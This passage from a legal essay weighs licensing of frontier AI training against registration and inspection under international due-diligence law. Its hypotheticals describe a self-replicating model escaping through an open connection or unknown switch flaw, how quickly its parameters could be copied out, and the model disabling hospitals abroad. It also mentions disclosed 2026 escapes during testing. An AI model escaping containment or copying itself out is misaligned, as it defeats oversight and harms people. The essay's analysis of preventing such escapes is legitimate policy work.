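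Political favoritism is harder to deal with because the person in charge of licensing may be the one abusing it. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical in which the administration lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. A president could also approve one company's model and block a rival's because his family had invested in the first company. The same power could let officials demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

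Requiring a license for training would add the danger that officials could quietly refuse an application and the public might never hear of it, whereas customers and journalists notice when officials block a finished product. The law should therefore require the agency to publish its criteria before anyone applies and to give written reasons for each refusal, with technical secrets removed. It should also forbid license conditions on a model's political opinions.

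Deadlines keep officials from blocking a project by ignoring it, but legislators must also decide what happens when the agency misses one. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous training runs begin, but if it counts as refusal, a hostile agency can block training by doing nothing. It is better to make the developer wait but let it immediately ask a court to order a decision. Judges would only have to decide whether the agency applied its published criteria to the evidence, not whether the model is safe.

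An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes an alternative that executive branch officials are considering. All frontier developers would belong to a *self-regulatory organization*, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. This arrangement would bring in technical expertise and make political interference harder, but it would increase the danger of capture by the industry. The government would still have to supervise the body closely, because the *Pulp Mills* test requires administrative control over private operators.

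The fear of abuse is a strong reason to limit an agency's discretion but a weaker reason to have no licensing law, because the US government restricted models in 2026 without such a law.

### Would developers move abroad?

A developer could try to avoid the license by training in another country. Guha and colleagues consider AI licensing particularly easy to evade this way. They compare it with export controls, which some companies have avoided by altering their products. The comparison is only indirect evidence that AI developers would leave, and direct evidence can't exist yet because no government is publicly known to require a training license.

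Moving abroad to avoid the license would be difficult for the largest developers. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and a small number of factories make almost all advanced chips. The governments that control this supply could allow exports only to data centers in countries that require an equivalent license, but they would have to use this power consistently. The Commerce Department has approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to China, almost nine times as many as the developer in the worked license has.

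A developer could also stay where it is and rent computers abroad. Cloud companies that check their customers could report large orders to the authorities. But a developer might run half the training with one provider and half with another, so neither sees a run above the threshold. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring a license for orders near the threshold as well. The providers would also have to share records, or each would see only its own part. Guha and colleagues point out that customer checks could become less effective as capable models need less compute.

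Training spread across many small sites would be even harder to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, but accepts that a competent developer might disguise the transfers. For now, though, most of the chips are in a few large data centers.

A government could also require its own companies to get a license wherever they train, and bar any developer from selling a model at home that it had trained abroad without an equivalent license. To avoid licensing, a company would then have to give up a large market as well as move its headquarters. These rules would have little effect on a developer that already works for a foreign government or does not need the market.

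International agreement would close more of these gaps than any one country could. Barnett argues that a state which slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires each side to verify what the other is doing. A license that adds a few weeks of review slows a country's developers less than a ban would, and other countries might copy it more readily. Controls on chips also work better before the chips leave the country, because officials can attach conditions to a new sale but may have no record of where smuggled chips are.

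## When would a state without training licenses breach its duty?

A government may prefer to wait until other countries license frontier training. Whether it breaks international law while it waits depends partly on which duty applies, because a state breaches some duties only when harm occurs and others as soon as it skips a required step.

### When a breach occurs

In 2001 the International Law Commission also adopted general articles on states' responsibility for wrongful acts. Under Article 14(3), a state with a duty to prevent an event breaches that duty when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's earlier work on the subject, had proposed a separate article under which a state would breach the duty only if the event happened, according to *State responsibility*, a record of the Commission's debates. The Commission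 later deleted his article but kept a rule on timing.

The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), known as the Bosnian Genocide case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, though it was not an accomplice. Under paragraph 431 of the judgment, the duty to act begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But a state that does nothing breaches the duty only if genocide takes place.

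Suppose a training run begins on January 1 and the model can replicate itself by March. Copies reach hospital computers abroad on April 10, and engineers remove the last one on May 20. The home state should have acted as soon as it ought to have known of the danger, perhaps in March. Under the Court's approach, though, its breach runs from April 10 to May 20, and the state would not have breached its duty if no copy had left the data center.

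How long a breach lasts depends on what the duty is meant to prevent. The Commission's commentary cites the Trail Smelter dispute, in which the breach lasted as long as the pollution did. It contrasts this with a duty to prevent certain information from being published, which may serve no purpose once the information is public. A model that keeps running on foreign machines resembles the continuing pollution. Stolen parameters posted online are closer to the published information, although later misuse of them could cause new harm.

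In the Bosnian Genocide case (2007), the Court said that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, not every duty to prevent. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, writes that only some duties of prevention require harm before a state can breach them. She contrasts that case with the litigation between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, where skipping an impact assessment was enough for a breach.

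### Is a missing license a breach in itself?

Most duties to protect others require an effort, as Coco and Dias point out, but the duty to carry out an impact assessment requires a specific result, which is that the assessment exists before the project starts. A duty to require authorization would work the same way. The state would breach it when a covered training run began without approval, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

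The breach might start even earlier. In *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, Crawford lists keeping in force a law that conflicts with a treaty as an example of a continuing wrongful act. A complaining state could argue that failing to pass a required law is one too.

All this assumes that custom contains a duty to license. The main text supporting such a duty is Article 6 of the Commission's articles on transboundary harm, which the International Court of Justice has not recognized as custom. If custom does come to require licenses, the rule will not apply to earlier conduct, so a custom that emerged in 2030 would not make a state responsible for an unlicensed run in 2027. An umpire applied this principle in the 1850s to claims over American ships from which British officials had freed enslaved people. He held Britain responsible for incidents that took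 place while the slave trade was still considered lawful, but not for those after nations had prohibited it.

Unless a customary rule requires states to license training, a state's failure to do so is only evidence that it took too little care. A neighboring state would normally have to wait for harm and then prove that due diligence required a license in the circumstances.

### The case for requiring a license

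Supporters of licensing can base their argument on the standard the International Court of Justice used in both the Bosnian Genocide case and its climate opinion, that a state must use all means reasonably available to it. Several combinations of controls will usually meet this standard, but if only one control can prevent the harm, the state must use it.

A state could breach its duty by leaving frontier training unlicensed. A model that spread abroad might do grave harm, and it might be impossible to remove every copy. The model could also escape before its developer had asked to release it, and governments' own testing bodies have warned them of this. Once training is under way, an order to stop may come too late, so officials need the power to refuse consent beforehand. The Commission's general commentary in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* likewise favors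 prevention over compensation, because money often cannot undo the damage.

Two other points in the Bosnian Genocide judgment support this argument. A state must act once it is aware of a serious danger, even if the harm is not certain, and it cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. A claimant would therefore have to show only that a license might have helped prevent the escape, not that it would have done so. But the Court also said that a state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take the measures within its power, which would be hard to say of a government with strict inspections.

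Frontier AI could plausibly cause grave harm, although most of the evidence comes from tests against easy targets. A state must take more care as the possible harm gets worse, even while the science is incomplete. But the severity of the harm does not determine whether the state should require a license or inspect more closely.

There is better evidence that the danger can arise before release, because the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during testing. But these breaches mainly support requiring consent before a model starts using tools. A requirement to get permission to continue training is still a training license, but it interferes with much less of the developer's work.

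Governments would find it hardest to deny that they had been warned. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, refers to AI self-replication, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has published tests of it. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice relied on less technical evidence that Serbia had been warned. It cited a United Nations report that Carl Bildt, a European Union negotiator, had raised his concern about Srebrenica with Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, on July 14, 1995.

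But that warning concerned a particular army in a particular place. The Court concluded that the authorities in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. General warnings about frontier models give a government good reason to find out who is training what, but they are weaker evidence that it should have stopped a particular run it knew nothing about.

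The least convincing claim is that only a license lets a state prevent harm in time. If developers must register a training run 30 days before it starts, and inspectors can block it from starting, officials have much the same opportunity to prevent the harm as under a license, provided they finish their checks within those 30 days.

### The case against

Opponents can reply that an obligation of conduct leaves the choice of means to the state. In *Pulp Mills*, for example, the Court did not require extra wastewater treatment. But the state must still use the means reasonably available. It may choose between two controls that protect other countries about equally well, but it cannot choose a much weaker one merely because the industry prefers it. Company promises alone are weak evidence that a state has adopted "rules", because a company can withdraw its promise and officials cannot enforce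 it.

Besson also notes that due diligence cannot always tell a state fully in advance what it must do, and that a court sometimes works this out only when it decides the case. A government that chooses registration over licensing therefore risks being found in breach later. After a disaster, judges would know more about how it happened than officials did when they made the choice, but they should judge that choice by what the officials knew or ought to have known at the time.

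Opponents can also point out that no government is publicly known to require a training license. This is nearly decisive evidence against a separate customary rule requiring licenses, but it is weaker evidence that a state without them has met its duty of due diligence, because a common practice can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked radios that could receive storm warnings, although carrying one was not yet the general custom. Still, judges would hesitate to call a government's failure manifest when no other government had done more.

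Scientific disagreement affects how much a state can reasonably ask of developers. A disputed risk can more easily justify a week-long inspection than a six-month delay, particularly when idle chips may cost millions of dollars a day. But inspections produce evidence that could settle the dispute, so a government that refuses to inspect its data centers has a weak defense if it argues that the danger is unproven.

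The best argument against requiring a license is that registration, inspection and a power to halt training may protect other countries just as well. That depends on how these measures work in practice.

### A license without inspectors

In a hypothetical case, developers in States A and B train the same trillion-parameter model. State A has a licensing statute but no inspectors, while State B has inspectors but no licensing requirement. Each training run lasts 145 days, and the model begins to use software tools on day 116. On day 120, a copy reaches computers in State C and disables the systems of three hospitals. Two patients die.

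| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A license, with isolation from the internet as a condition | Registration 30 days ahead, isolation, a limit on outgoing data and a power to halt runs |
| Before training | Officials approve the developer's written plan | Inspectors try to break out of the network, and the developer repairs two faults |
| During training | Nobody visits; an engineer opens an internet connection on day 30 and leaves it open | Inspectors visit every month and watch live data on chip use and network traffic |
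| The escape | The copy leaves through the open connection | The copy leaves through a flaw in a network switch that even its manufacturer did not know about |
| The response | Officials hear of it from State C a week later | Officials halt the run within an hour and warn State C the same day |

*Pulp Mills* requires a state to have appropriate rules, some vigilance in enforcing them and administrative control over the company. State A's rule is stricter on paper because its developer could not start training without consent. State B's rules are also binding and address the same danger. Neither state breaches its duty merely because of the form its law takes.

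State A fails on vigilance because the connection stayed open for 90 days, in breach of the license, and no official could have noticed. In *Pulp Mills*, one high pollution reading did not prove that Uruguay had enforced its rules poorly, but Uruguay had been testing the river. State A had no monitoring that could show whether the open connection was a rare mistake or normal practice. It also had no real administrative control, since officials read a plan but never checked whether the developer was following it.

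State B tested the barriers, had the faults repaired and reacted quickly, which is what a careful government could reasonably do. The escape does not in itself prove a breach. State C could still win if it showed that competent inspectors would have found the flaw in the switch. If the assessment before the run had confirmed a risk of significant harm, State C could also complain that State B had not told other countries about the run, which is the kind of procedural failure Uruguay lost on.

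State A might argue that it could not afford inspectors. A poor country may get some allowance for its limited means, but State A could have charged a fee to the developer, which was using millions of dollars' worth of computing a day. State A might also argue that the developer, not the government, broke the license. That would not help either, because a state answers for its own negligence, as Besson explains, and State C is complaining about the missing inspections.

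Even if State C proves a breach, it may not receive compensation. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court awarded none for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not be certain enough that action by Serbia would have averted it. It treated a declaration of breach as sufficient redress. State C has a stronger claim to compensation than Bosnia had, because an inspector who checked for outside connections between days 30 and 120 would very probably have found the open one. If the copy had instead left State A through the unknown flaw in the switch, State C might have obtained only a declaration.

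The same requirement would make it hard to recover money for a missing license, because the claimant would have to show that the authority would have refused permission or set a condition that prevented the escape. In State A, the authority approved the plan.

If State C can prove that State A's negligence caused the harm, the developer's share of the fault does not normally reduce what State A owes. Crawford gives the mines in the Corfu Channel case as an example. But State C must act reasonably to limit the damage. If it left hospital computers connected for a month after learning they were infected, it could lose compensation for the damage it might have avoided.

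### Changing the facts in State B

Now suppose State B's law lets developers register up to two weeks after training starts. Inspectors would no longer be able to test the network before training, and State B could not be sure that anyone had assessed the risk in time. If the run posed a risk of significant harm abroad, State B might breach its duty to assess that risk before any copy escaped. It could correct this by requiring earlier registration and a risk assessment, without requiring a license.

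The result would be different if State B required advance notice but the developer hid the run, which a developer can also do under a licensing system. State C would then have to show that State B should have noticed the run, for instance because 100,000 chips in one place use a great deal of electricity.

Next, suppose that inspectors warn State B on day 110 that the model has replicated itself twice in a sealed test network. The minister responsible worries about falling behind foreign rivals and lets training continue, and the copy escapes on day 120. State B would very probably be in breach, because it knew of a serious danger and had the power to stop it. The Court faulted Serbia for much the same reason, since Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it.

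A license requirement might not have saved the hospitals, since the same minister might have signed the license. But if training with tools had needed written approval, it could have begun on day 116 only if the minister approved it. Without that requirement, the minister could let it begin by doing nothing.

A run that is too fast to stop causes State B more trouble. Suppose that the developer wants the model to practice on the live internet, so the data center cannot be sealed. The model has to send large files as part of its work, which rules out a strict limit on outgoing data and makes it hard for an automatic alarm to recognize a copy. The model's parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, as calculated earlier, or 16,000 gigabits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a complete copy would need

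16,000 ÷ 10 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. If the model first compressed the copy to a quarter of its size, the transfer would take less than seven minutes. State B's officials need an hour to notice a problem, decide what to do and shut down the run. They would stop the training after the copy had gone.

State B could not excuse itself by claiming *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible. Besson notes that a state cannot rely on *force majeure* if its own negligence contributed to the situation, and State B could have compared the two times before training began.

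State B could still prevent the harm by forbidding the run during the 30 days after registration. But suppose the inspectors need 45 days to check the developer's safeguards. The developer could then lawfully start on day 31, before they know whether the safeguards work. A notice period of 60 days would help, but only if the inspectors always finished within that time. State B could instead order every run to wait until the inspectors had finished, but that would amount to requiring a license.

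Only prior authorization would satisfy the duty if a run could cause grave harm abroad faster than anyone could stop it and officials could not be sure of finishing their checks before the notice period ended. The developer would then have to wait for consent, because a single unchecked run could do damage that no later order could undo. Training on text alone in a sealed data center does not meet these conditions. Training with tools on the live internet comes much closer, especially if the model can already carry out most steps of self-replication. A state could therefore require a license only for that stage and let the earlier text training go ahead under registration and inspection.
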